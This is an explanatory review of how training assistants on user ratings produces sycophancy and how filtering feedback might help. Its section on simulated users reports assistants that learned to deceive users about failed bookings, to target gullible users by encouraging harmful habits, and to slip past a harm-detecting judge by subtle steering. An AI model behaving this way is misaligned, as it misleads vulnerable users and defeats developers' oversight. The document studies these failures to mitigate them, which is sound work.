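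The margins also include cases where the user was right and where a developer would want raters to prefer agreement. On valid factual claims, the margin was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena, well above each dataset's average.

The datasets differ in the more worrying cases, where the user's claim was wrong or doubtful. The table gives margins in percentage points.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
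|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

When a user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by a wide margin. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured it only slightly, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every group with more than 100 comparisons. In a group of about 100, chance alone could move the margin by about 14 points either way, so the small margins against the more agreeable response may only mean that the annotators had no clear preference.

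The audit also has a stricter measure, under which a response fails only if it agreed when it should have challenged the user. In most pairs, both responses passed or both failed. When only one failed, raters preferred it 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. The margins were +2.0, +2.3 and +0.1 points.

Raters also disliked the opposite mistake, challenging a user who is right. In Chatbot Arena, the response that wrongly challenged the user was preferred in 2.2% of pairs and rejected in 6.3%, a margin of −4.1 points. That is twice the size of the margin for unwarranted agreement. So when voters favoured agreeable responses, they were often rejecting mistaken corrections. A developer who removed this preference to reduce sycophancy would also remove useful evidence about needless corrections.

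These measurements depend on the grader, which matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples and did about as well on a separate set of 99. If it erred at the same rate in the audit, about 15% of pairs would contain at least one wrong grade, which is similar to the share of pairs in which only one response failed the stricter test. Random errors would make a real preference look smaller, so the true margins on that test could be larger than reported. Moral claims are even harder to grade, because raters might disagree that a claim is invalid.

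### Why the datasets differ

The margins may differ between datasets partly because the conversations differ. HH-RLHF has more valid claims, while Chatbot Arena has more invalid ones and more users who resist disagreement. About 37% of the Community Alignment examples include a claim about the user's own character or state of mind, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. But the margins also differ within a single kind of claim, such as invalid moral claims, so the mix of conversations can't be the whole explanation.

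Language doesn't seem to explain the small margin either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis on the English part of Community Alignment and found a margin of +0.7 points, even smaller than for the whole dataset. Annotators in the United States favoured agreement by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims (375 comparisons), but favoured the less agreeable response by 14.2 points on contested claims that users made about themselves (267 comparisons). An average near zero can hide a bias toward agreement about facts and a bias against it on personal matters.

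The task raters were given may matter more. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged helpfulness in the role of the user, while Chatbot Arena's voters could pick whichever answer they liked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have had values in mind, because the dataset exists to study values. This is plausible, but they did not test it by having people rate the same responses under different instructions.

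The remaining explanation, which Shapira and colleagues conjecture, is that people are more biased when they judge answers to their own messages. Someone who has just defended a decision has a reason to reward support that a stranger doesn't have. The results for invalid moral claims fit this idea. Chatbot Arena's voters, who wrote their own questions, favoured agreement by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 for HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. But the two groups favoured agreement almost equally overall, and the crowdworkers favoured it slightly more on the stricter test. If writing the prompt generally made people more biased, the effect should have appeared in those results too.

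The experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't support the conjecture either. Approval raised quality ratings by 0.46 points when participants discussed their own conflicts, and by 0.64 and 0.90 points when they imagined someone else's. The comparison is loose, because the live chats about participants' own conflicts were longer and the conflicts were more ambiguous. A direct test would show the same pair of responses to the person who wrote the message and to a stranger, and none of these studies did that. If the conjecture is right, a developer could reduce the bias by asking other people to rate some conversations, but those raters would know less about what the user needed.

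### Where the bias is concentrated

The most consistent warning sign of a preference for agreement in the audit is a user's low openness to criticism. The grader rated openness as low if the user sounded defensive, wanted validation or treated the matter as settled, and as high if they invited criticism. On contested claims from users with low openness, the margin in favour of agreement was 18.8 points in Chatbot Arena, 19.5 in HH-RLHF and 6.2 in Community Alignment. When users in Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim but were open to criticism, the margin was −3.5 points, so voters slightly favoured the response that agreed less.

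A developer could detect low openness automatically, since it is visible in the conversation. But low openness also goes with a stronger preference for agreement when the user is right. For valid claims, the margin in Chatbot Arena was 21.8 points at low openness and 13.4 at high openness, and the other two datasets show the same pattern. Defensive users seem to reward agreement more whether they are right or wrong. So openness helps a developer find conversations in which users strongly favour agreement, but it doesn't identify which ratings are wrong.

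The stakes of a conversation are a less reliable guide to the margin. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin increased from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. A rule that discounted ratings on high-stakes questions would therefore target the conversations with the largest margin in Chatbot Arena, but some of those with the smallest in HH-RLHF.

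Checking whether the user's claim is true separates good approval from bad more directly, but somebody has to judge the claim. This is feasible for facts but much harder for a user's account of an argument with their sister. Even when a claim is clearly invalid, whether the bias favours agreement or disagreement depends on the raters. A developer therefore can't assume that a pattern found in Chatbot Arena will hold in their own product, especially if it collects thumbs ratings given in passing. None of the three datasets contains ratings of that kind.

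Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing a dataset for these patterns before reweighting it. They also suggest that in a dataset full of valid claims, raters may favour agreement for good reasons, but a reward model trained on their ratings could still learn to score agreement highly in general. Searching for bad ratings would not find this bias, because the ratings would contain no mistakes. How often this happens is unknown, because they audited the labels without training any models on them.

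## Does it help to discard feedback from emotional or opinionated conversations?

Raters favour agreement more in some conversations than in others, so a developer might discard ratings from conversations where this preference is strongest. This may help somewhat, but a filter on topic removes many good ratings and doesn't reduce the bias in the conversations it misses. A search of the preprint literature found no experiment that drops emotional or opinionated conversations from user feedback, retrains an assistant and measures its sycophancy. The closest evidence is an experiment in which a language model rejected harmful training examples, and older work on keeping trolls out of chatbot data.

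### How to build a filter

A developer who wants to filter out emotional conversations first has to define "emotional", which is hard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a test set of 3,298 messages meant to tempt an assistant into agreeing, each designed around one of seven tactics, such as emotional pressure, flattery or hostility. Two automated judges read 210 of the messages without being told the intended tactic. Both found that tactic in 76% of the messages, but both judged it the main tactic in only 23%. Real conversations are probably no easier to classify, so two reasonable definitions of an emotional conversation could remove quite different data.

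Conversations in which the user expresses a belief are easier to recognise, because a judge only has to find a view that the response may endorse or question. But in the audit of preference datasets, users made some kind of claim in at least a quarter of the sampled Chatbot Arena examples and at least a third of those from HH-RLHF. Many of those claims were plain factual statements, and a developer who discarded every conversation containing a claim would lose a large share of the data.

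The next step is to detect emotional or opinionated conversations, using either a classifier or a language-model judge. A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples, and it uses little enough compute to run on millions of conversations. A language-model judge uses more compute per conversation, but it follows written instructions that a developer can change in an afternoon.

Either kind of detector can end up finding agreement instead of sycophancy. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one safeguard. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, on exchanges in which a professor states a belief and asks the assistant for its own. They labeled a reply sycophantic only if the assistant agreed with a false claim. Among the examples of honest replies, 29% were agreements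 with a professor who was right, so a probe that had learned only to spot agreement would misclassify them. Grading the user's claim first, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did in their audit, guards against the same mistake.

Finally, the developer decides how much feedback to discard when the detector finds emotional or opinionated content. Dropping the whole conversation is simplest, because the detector only has to identify the topic. But this also discards the user's ratings of anything else in the conversation, such as a recipe or a piece of code.

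Dropping a single rating wastes less data, but somebody, or some model, usually has to decide whether the user was right.

Dropping raters makes sense if a few people produce most of the bad ratings. But identifying those people requires several ratings from each user, which many users never give, and dropping them discards their sensible ratings too. It also raises the question of whose preferences the assistant stops learning from.

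### Filtering by topic and filtering by label

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a developer has 100,000 rated conversations, of which 10,000 are belief-laden. Of the belief-laden ones, 3,000 have a rating that rewards sycophancy, and for simplicity, no other conversations do. The detector catches 80% of the belief-laden conversations (its recall) and mistakenly flags 10% of the others (its false-positive rate).

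The filter removes 8,000 belief-laden conversations and 9,000 others. Only 2,400 of these 17,000 (14%) had a bad rating. The filter misses 2,000 belief-laden conversations, and 600 of them (30%) have bad ratings, the same share as before filtering.

A better detector would not change the share of bad ratings. At 95% recall, only 500 belief-laden conversations would remain, but 150 of them would still have bad ratings, because the detector selects conversations by topic and removes good and bad ratings within that topic at the same rate. A reward model learns how to score agreement with a mistaken user largely from how raters divided over such responses. The filter leaves it fewer of these ratings to learn from, but they are divided in the same proportions.

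The topic filter does reduce the share of bad ratings in the whole dataset, from 3% to 0.7%. That would help if the reward model learns from all its data to reward agreement in general and applies this everywhere. But the filter also removes most of the belief-laden data, so the reward model has to score belief-laden conversations by extrapolating from others.

Now suppose the developer uses a judge that assesses each rating rather than the conversation's topic. It catches 80% of the bad ratings and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. The developer could run it on every conversation, or only on the 17,000 that the topic detector flagged.

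| | No filter | Topic filter | Judge on every rating | Judge on flagged conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings removed | 0 | 17,000 | 12,100 | 3,380 |
| Bad ratings among those removed | 0 | 2,400 (14%) | 2,400 (20%) | 1,920 (57%) |
| Belief-laden conversations left | 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,900 | 7,520 |
| Bad ratings among those left | 3,000 (30%) | 600 (30%) | 600 (9%) | 1,080 (14%) |

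Running the judge on every rating removes as many bad ratings as the topic filter does and keeps more than three times as many belief-laden conversations, with a much smaller share of bad ratings among them. Using the topic detector only to choose which ratings the judge reads removes far less data and still halves the share. Even a judge that caught only half of the bad ratings would cut the share from 30% to 19% if it ran on every rating.

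The example favors the judge by assuming that its mistakes are random, when in practice it would probably make most of them on moral and personal questions. The example may also understate how well the topic filter works. If the detector notices defensive users most easily, and they give more of the bad ratings, a smaller share of the conversations it misses will have bad ratings. For example, if 2,800 of the 3,000 bad ratings were in conversations that it flagged, only 10% of the remaining 2,000 conversations would have bad ratings. A developer can check this by reading a few hundred of the conversations that the filter let through.

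In the audit of preference datasets, raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right. A topic filter would remove many of those ratings, which is another reason to filter by label instead.

### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains an assistant on thumbs ratings and tries to filter out the harmful ones. This is the most thorough experiment on filtering user feedback so far, although it used language models in place of real users.

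The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. A second language model rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10, following instructions about what the user wanted. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The team trained the assistant on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad, so there was no separate reward model. They then collected new conversations with the updated assistant and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

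| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat about a problem such as gambling or drinking | Support for the harmful habit | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked |
| Advice on trying something risky for the first time | Conversations after which the user had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
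| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

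Not every user of a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to drink, so the team divided the simulated users into a majority who rewarded honest advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement. The background notes for the minority described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same model gave opposite advice in response to almost identical messages from two people with different character traits.

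The assistant learned to target gullible users even when it wasn't told who they were. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in saying that one group liked red and the other liked blue, and the assistant learned to target the red group even faster. The team suggests that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, and the assistant could tell them apart only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the users who rewarded harmful behavior and 20% of those with the others.

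These results are a problem for filtering by topic or type of user, because the assistant may learn a cue that no developer would think to look for. Harmful habits also spread between settings. A model trained only on advice about risky actions went on to lie about bookings, so even if emotional conversations were removed from the data, the assistant could still bring a habit learned elsewhere into them.

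### What the mitigations achieved

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety data into each round of training, using examples from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public set of human preferences about safe responses. This reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting very little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

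The sycophancy and toxicity tests were poor at detecting the harm. Training on the simulated ratings often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the starting model. General tests rarely contain the cues that trigger behavior a model shows only to a small group of users.

The second mitigation was a filter. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed any in which the assistant's behaviour was harmful. This is closer to filtering by label than by topic, because the judge assessed the assistant's replies, not the subject of the conversation. The team compared four versions:

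- a short instruction to flag harmful, problematic or inappropriate replies;
- a long list of principles covering matters such as honesty, human rights and medical advice;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2;
- the short instruction again, but with vetoed conversations added to the training data as bad examples instead of discarded.

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the versions was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't work. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned instead to steer users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Users gave this good ratings, and the judge usually let it through. Users would have discovered the original lie when they turned up without a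 ticket, but a user who has been talked out of a trip may never find out why.

The researchers were surprised by how poorly the filter worked, and had given it more help than they had planned. In the booking setting, the judge's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

They found different explanations for different settings. In the booking and risky-action settings, the judge missed subtle steering, so a lot of harmful behaviour remained in the filtered data. In the therapy and political settings, the judge worked as intended, and the remaining conversations were much milder than the assistant's average output. But the assistant learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the judge had classified as harmless.

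That second result is harder to fix with a better judge. One likely reason for it is that the positive examples left after filtering were still ones users had rated highly, so they leaned toward whatever encouragement got past the judge. Each round then started from a model that leaned slightly further that way. This is consistent with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, since training makes high-scoring responses more likely and a filter removes only the clearest examples. A developer who filters and trains once would face less of this drift than one who repeats the cycle with every release.

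Filtering might have looked worse with real users or better with a stronger judge. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a current model would probably catch more of the steering. GPT-4o-mini also measured most of the harm. It had more specific instructions for that than for judging, but it could still have missed some of the same things.

The simulations were harsher than ordinary use in other ways. The booking tool kept failing, and the assistant's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless it told them, which comes close to suggesting that it lie. The simulated users who took a risky action always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does.

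### Do real users reward harmful responses?

Some evidence from a real product supports their premise. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with ratings, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs up more often than the baseline rate. In some of the flagged conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed elaborate stories of persecution.

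The ratings don't prove that users wanted to be misled. Some may have been grateful for a ready-made answer to a difficult question, and the researchers suggest that the pattern could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else. They didn't train a model on these ratings, but they found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes preferred the more worrying reply in artificial test conversations.

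Severe cases are hard to filter because they are rare. The most common severe problem, distortion of a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Suppose the rate were exactly one in a thousand and the developer used the hypothetical detector described earlier, with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. Among 100,000 conversations, it would catch 80 of the 100 severe cases and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so fewer than 1% of the conversations it removed would be severe. The problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, so a developer could search there first, although these are also the conversations where people most need an assistant that has learned to support them well.

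Assistants already respond to information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 commercial and open models with and without a paragraph describing the user. Adding a matching description directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This suggests that models also tailor agreement to the person outside the simulations, though it doesn't show that user ratings caused the effect.

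### Removing unreliable raters

If a small group of users gives the harmful feedback, a developer could try to remove those users instead of individual conversations. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They were preparing to train chatbots on conversations with the public, some of whom would try to teach the chatbot to misbehave. They simulated trolls by corrupting the labels in a clean dataset of safe and unsafe messages, then trained a classifier on 200 messages, about ten from each user, with half of the users acting as trolls.

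Their filters compare each user's label with a prediction. The developer splits the data into parts and trains a model on all but one of them. The developer then uses that model to predict the labels in the part left out, and repeats this for every part. A label that contradicts the prediction is suspicious. The simplest filter drops suspicious examples, while another drops every example from any user with too many of them. A third does both, removing the worst users and then the suspicious examples from the rest. The last combines the two kinds of evidence in a score:

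score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels.

Trust in a label is the probability the model assigns to it, and the developer sets α between 0 and 1. As a hypothetical example, suppose α and the cut-off are both 0.5 and a user's label has a trust of 0.4. If the user's other labels have an average trust of 0.9, the score is 0.65 and the developer keeps the example. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.3 and the developer drops it.

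The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test data. In the second column, trolls reversed the label 80% of the time. In the last column, they wrote only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and marked them all as safe.

| Filter | Honest users only | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who mark subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
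| Drop suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Drop the worst users, then suspicious examples | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Information about users clearly helps, but removing users entirely was often worse than removing individual examples, because trolls also gave some correct labels. When trolls reversed labels, even the best filter found only 83% of the bad labels, and almost half of the examples it removed had been correct.

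None of the filters helped in the last column, and most made the results worse. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse, so the model meant to spot suspicious labels had no correct examples to learn from. Feedback on flattery may have the same weakness. If nearly everyone who receives subtle validation approves of it, a filter that learns from those ratings will treat approval as normal and may flag the few users who objected.

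Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on 527 messages from people who had talked to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Combining evidence across a user's messages identified poor-quality messages better than judging each one alone. The test covered what people wrote, not how they rated the chatbot, and the team did not retrain the chatbot on the filtered data. The chatbot's report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), describes a plan to use such filters for continual learning. Users who gave a thumbs down could also state a reason, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). A candid reason would help a developer distinguish a user who found an error from one who disliked being contradicted.

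Filters on raters can also fail abruptly. Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate notes that add context to posts, excludes raters it scores as unhelpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that this filter caught almost all bad raters until their number passed a threshold, and then stopped removing them. When the bad raters coordinated, most of the raters it removed were honest. Switching the filter off made little difference to the system's error rates.

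Sycophancy is harder to filter out than trolling because the ratings that encourage it come mostly from ordinary users. Voters in Chatbot Arena favoured unwarranted agreement only slightly. A person with such a mild preference doesn't stand out from other users, and may be an excellent judge of code or recipes. Rater filters seem best suited to spam, sabotage and accounts that approve of everything.

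### The missing experiment

A company with its own ratings could test this directly without much difficulty. It would train one reward model on all the data, one after a topic filter, one after a label filter and one after dropping the same number of conversations at random. The random removal is a control, because losing 17% of the data can change a model regardless of which conversations are dropped. The company would then measure how much each model favours agreeing with the user on prompts where the user is wrong. It would also check prompts where the user is right, since a filter might teach the reward model to favour needless corrections.

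The company would also need to train an assistant with each reward model, because the simulated bookings show that an assistant can find a way around a filter that looks effective in the data. Meta tried filtering the heart reactions it used to train its chatbot, with little gain.

Even a successful filter on user ratings would not change the earlier stages of training. Yang and colleagues studied three open model families, and in each one the four training datasets that most strongly produced the internal pattern of sycophancy all came from supervised fine-tuning. A developer with a reliable detector of unwarranted agreement might therefore get more from it by also running it on the supervised fine-tuning conversations.

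## What does a reward model do with conversations it never saw?

Filtering removes conversations from the training data, but people still bring their beliefs and quarrels to the assistant. If a developer trains the assistant on such prompts, the reward model scores every response using patterns it learned from the conversations that remained. If users usually preferred agreeing responses in those conversations, the reward model may score agreement highly everywhere, including where the user is wrong.

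### Where the scores come from

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how training on one preference pair changes the score of an unrelated response. They studied the usual design, a language model with a small output layer. The language model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and the output layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training on a pair changes the score of a new response by

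step size × surprise × [h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))],

where h is the representation and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and summing. Surprise is the probability that the reward model had given to the rejected response winning. A new response therefore gains if its representation is closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one, whether or not the two share any words or a topic. The derivation holds the representations fixed, which real training doesn't, but the team's experiments with full training gave results that fit it.

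In one of those experiments, the prompts asked whether the assistant agreed with a statement, and the chosen response always agreed while the rejected one disagreed. The resulting reward models preferred agreement every time on statements they had not seen, even in new wording. Every label favored agreement, which does not happen in real datasets, but the result shows how easily a reward model picks up agreement as a general feature.

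### A worked case

Suppose a filter has removed the conversations in which users hold false beliefs, most of the remaining conversations contain valid claims, and the agreeing response wins 57% of the time. The audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues implies roughly this win rate for valid factual claims in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, if ties count as half a win. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 57% win rate means the agreeing response scores ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28, higher than the other response.

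If the reward model has learned only that agreement scores 0.28 higher than disagreement, it will apply the same difference when a user has a false belief. At a pressure of 4, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(4 × 0.28), or about 3.1. An assistant that initially agreed with the false belief 20% of the time will then agree about 44% of the time, even though no rater approved of a false claim.

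This could be better or worse than not filtering, depending on the ratings that the filter removed. For invalid moral claims, the audit's margins amount to win rates for agreement of about 62% in Chatbot Arena and 52% in HH-RLHF. With these rates, the same calculation gives 63% and 25% agreement. So the filter would help for Chatbot Arena, lowering agreement from 63% to 44%, but hurt for HH-RLHF, raising it from 25% to 44%. These figures are only illustrative, since the audit measured degrees of agreement and not a choice between agreeing and correcting.

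The reward model can avoid the problem if its representation also records whether a response is right. On valid claims, the agreeing response is also the accurate one, so training raises the weights of both features. On a false belief, one response agrees and the other is accurate, so the outcome depends on how prominent accuracy is in the representation. If agreement has size 1, accuracy has size s, and training starts from zero weights, the formula above gives accuracy s times the weight of agreement. The agreeing response's lead on a false belief is then 0.28 × (1 − s²) / (1 + s²), as the invented cases in this table show.

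| Size of accuracy relative to agreement (s) | Lead of agreement on valid claims | Lead of agreement on false beliefs | Agreement with a false belief at pressure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not represented) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.17 | 11% |

All four reward models fit the filtered data equally well, so a test on more conversations of the same kind could not tell them apart. Only pairs in which the user is wrong would reveal a difference, and the filter removed those pairs.

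### Do reward models pick up accuracy or something that goes with it?

Experiments on how reward models handle unfamiliar kinds of conversation are not encouraging. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, fine-tuned reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, across 69 such changes. Some transfers worked surprisingly well. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. But the reward models often failed tests in which the answer that followed the instruction was not the one that sounded more like ordinary internet text. Some preferred an answer that disobeyed the instruction if the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying.

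Across all tests, the fine-tuned model chose correctly 66% of the time on average, but it agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks whichever response is more predictable as text. Larger models did no better on the tests designed to expose such shortcuts. The best remedy, which looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad, scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest changes. Current models probably represent truth more clearly than these 2023 models, but a clear representation isn't enough if the output layer gives it little weight, as seems to have happened by default in the reward model behind Claude 2.

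More recently, Razin and colleagues measured how much accuracy reward models lose on unfamiliar material. Models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on general chat picked the preferred response 75.2% of the time on new pairs from the same dataset, but 62.1% of the time on maths and code. Those trained on maths alone scored 97.1% on maths and 50.5% on chat and code, which is no better than guessing. A second type of reward model, which computes its score from the language model's own probabilities, did worse on chat (64.6%) and better on maths and code (72.0%). Accuracy on familiar conversations is therefore a poor guide to which reward model will do best on conversations that a filter removed.

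Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found something similar between datasets that are supposed to measure the same quality. They used a small reward model to label training pairs for a larger one, then checked whether the larger model outperformed its teacher. In one case, a larger model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on that data but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset. The team's remedy penalises the larger model when its representations drift from those it had before training. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one model trained this way still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. The penalty could in principle help to preserve a representation of truth, but none of the tests isolated false beliefs.

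### Evidence from filtered training text

Researchers had already seen side effects of filtering when they tried to make language models less toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The method closest to filtering trained the model further on comments that annotators had marked as non-toxic. The others used a toxicity classifier or a second model to steer or select the output.

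The methods reduced toxic output but made the models worse at predicting harmless text, especially tweets in African American English or tweets that mentioned minority identities. With one steering method, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of 2.1 on ordinary harmless tweets and 4.3 on those mentioning minority identities. Crowdworkers also rated the continuations lower when the prompt was in African American English. Xu and colleagues trace this to the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often misread it as toxic, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so the methods treated the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity.

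A filter for emotional or opinionated conversations could fail in the same way. If the detector misclassifies an expressive writing style as a plea for validation, it will remove more of the feedback from people who write that way, and the reward model will score responses to them by extrapolating from everyone else's feedback. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 lost some of its ability to handle the dialect, whereas a reward model starts from a language model that can already handle it. The reward model instead loses evidence of what those users find helpful.

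Newer work on preference data raises a different problem, that the examples that teach agreement may be impossible to find. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the open model OLMo 3 7B. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The researchers asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then had the user object. The model gave up the right answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterwards.

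The team found no sycophancy in the preference data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. The trained assistant's sycophancy seems to have come from the choice of models that wrote the responses. In half of the dataset, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user's objection. An assistant trained on that half alone gave in 35% of the time. When the team swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the assistant gave in 0.6% of the time. Across 15 assistants trained on responses from different pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the assistants' sycophancy.

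Filtering had only weak effects on sycophancy, apparently because each example carried a tiny part of the signal. The team used a probe of the model's internal activity to rank roughly 260,000 examples by how much they seemed to contribute to sycophancy, and removed up to 60,000. The same method had worked for other unwanted behaviours.

The finding may not carry over fully to user feedback. About half of the labels came from a rule about which model wrote the response, and most of the others came from an AI judge rather than users. DPO also generalises differently from a separate reward model. The size of the effect is uncertain too, since Yang and colleagues tested the same OLMo model with other questions and objections and found at most a modest rise. But the mechanism doesn't require anyone to like being agreed with. If a company collects votes between a strong model and a weak one, and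 users choose the strong one for its better answers, training on those votes could reinforce the strong model's habits as well as its quality, even if the conversations are on neutral subjects.

### Covering the removed conversations

One remedy is to get the reward for the removed conversations from another source, such as expert raters or, where the user's claim is factual, automatic checks. In the worked case, a second reward with equal weight would have to score corrections at least 0.28 above agreement on false beliefs to cancel the first reward's bias toward agreement. Han and colleagues at Meta did this for their heart signal, which scored justified refusals too low because users rarely put a heart on them. When filtering out such examples brought only marginal gains, they left the data largely as it was and relied on a separate safety reward. However, each kind of removed conversation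 needs its own trusted labels, and a filter is most likely to remove the kinds that are hardest to label, such as family disputes.

The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived is a cheaper version of the same idea. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts λ from the reward of any agreeing response, where

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of correcting responses),

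or zero if that is negative. The weights are the e^(β × reward) of the earlier formula. In the worked case λ is 0.28, and the assistant's agreement stays at its starting rate of 20%. The difficulty is in detecting the false belief and the agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, a response can endorse one by what it leaves out, and an assistant that trains against an unreliable detector will tend toward the endorsements that the detector misses. The detector can also meet kinds of conversation that it never saw in training, so it may fail in the same places as the reward model.

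Another remedy is to use each reward model only on prompts like those it was trained on. Han and colleagues scored real users' prompts with the heart model and prompts that invite unsafe answers with the safety model, and found it important to keep each model within its own domain. By the same logic, a developer who filtered out belief-laden conversations would keep belief-laden prompts away from the user-trained reward model, so its higher scores for agreement would never directly reward agreement with a false belief. The assistant could still generalise, however. Harmful habits spread from one setting to another in simulations by Williams and colleagues, and an assistant rewarded for agreeing with valid claims may likewise agree more elsewhere. The restriction also depends on the same imperfect detector as the filter.

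### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The developer can average their scores, or subtract a penalty that grows with how much the models disagree. This approach is used because the models tend to disagree more on unfamiliar material. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes experiments in which scores varied substantially more on data unlike the training set.

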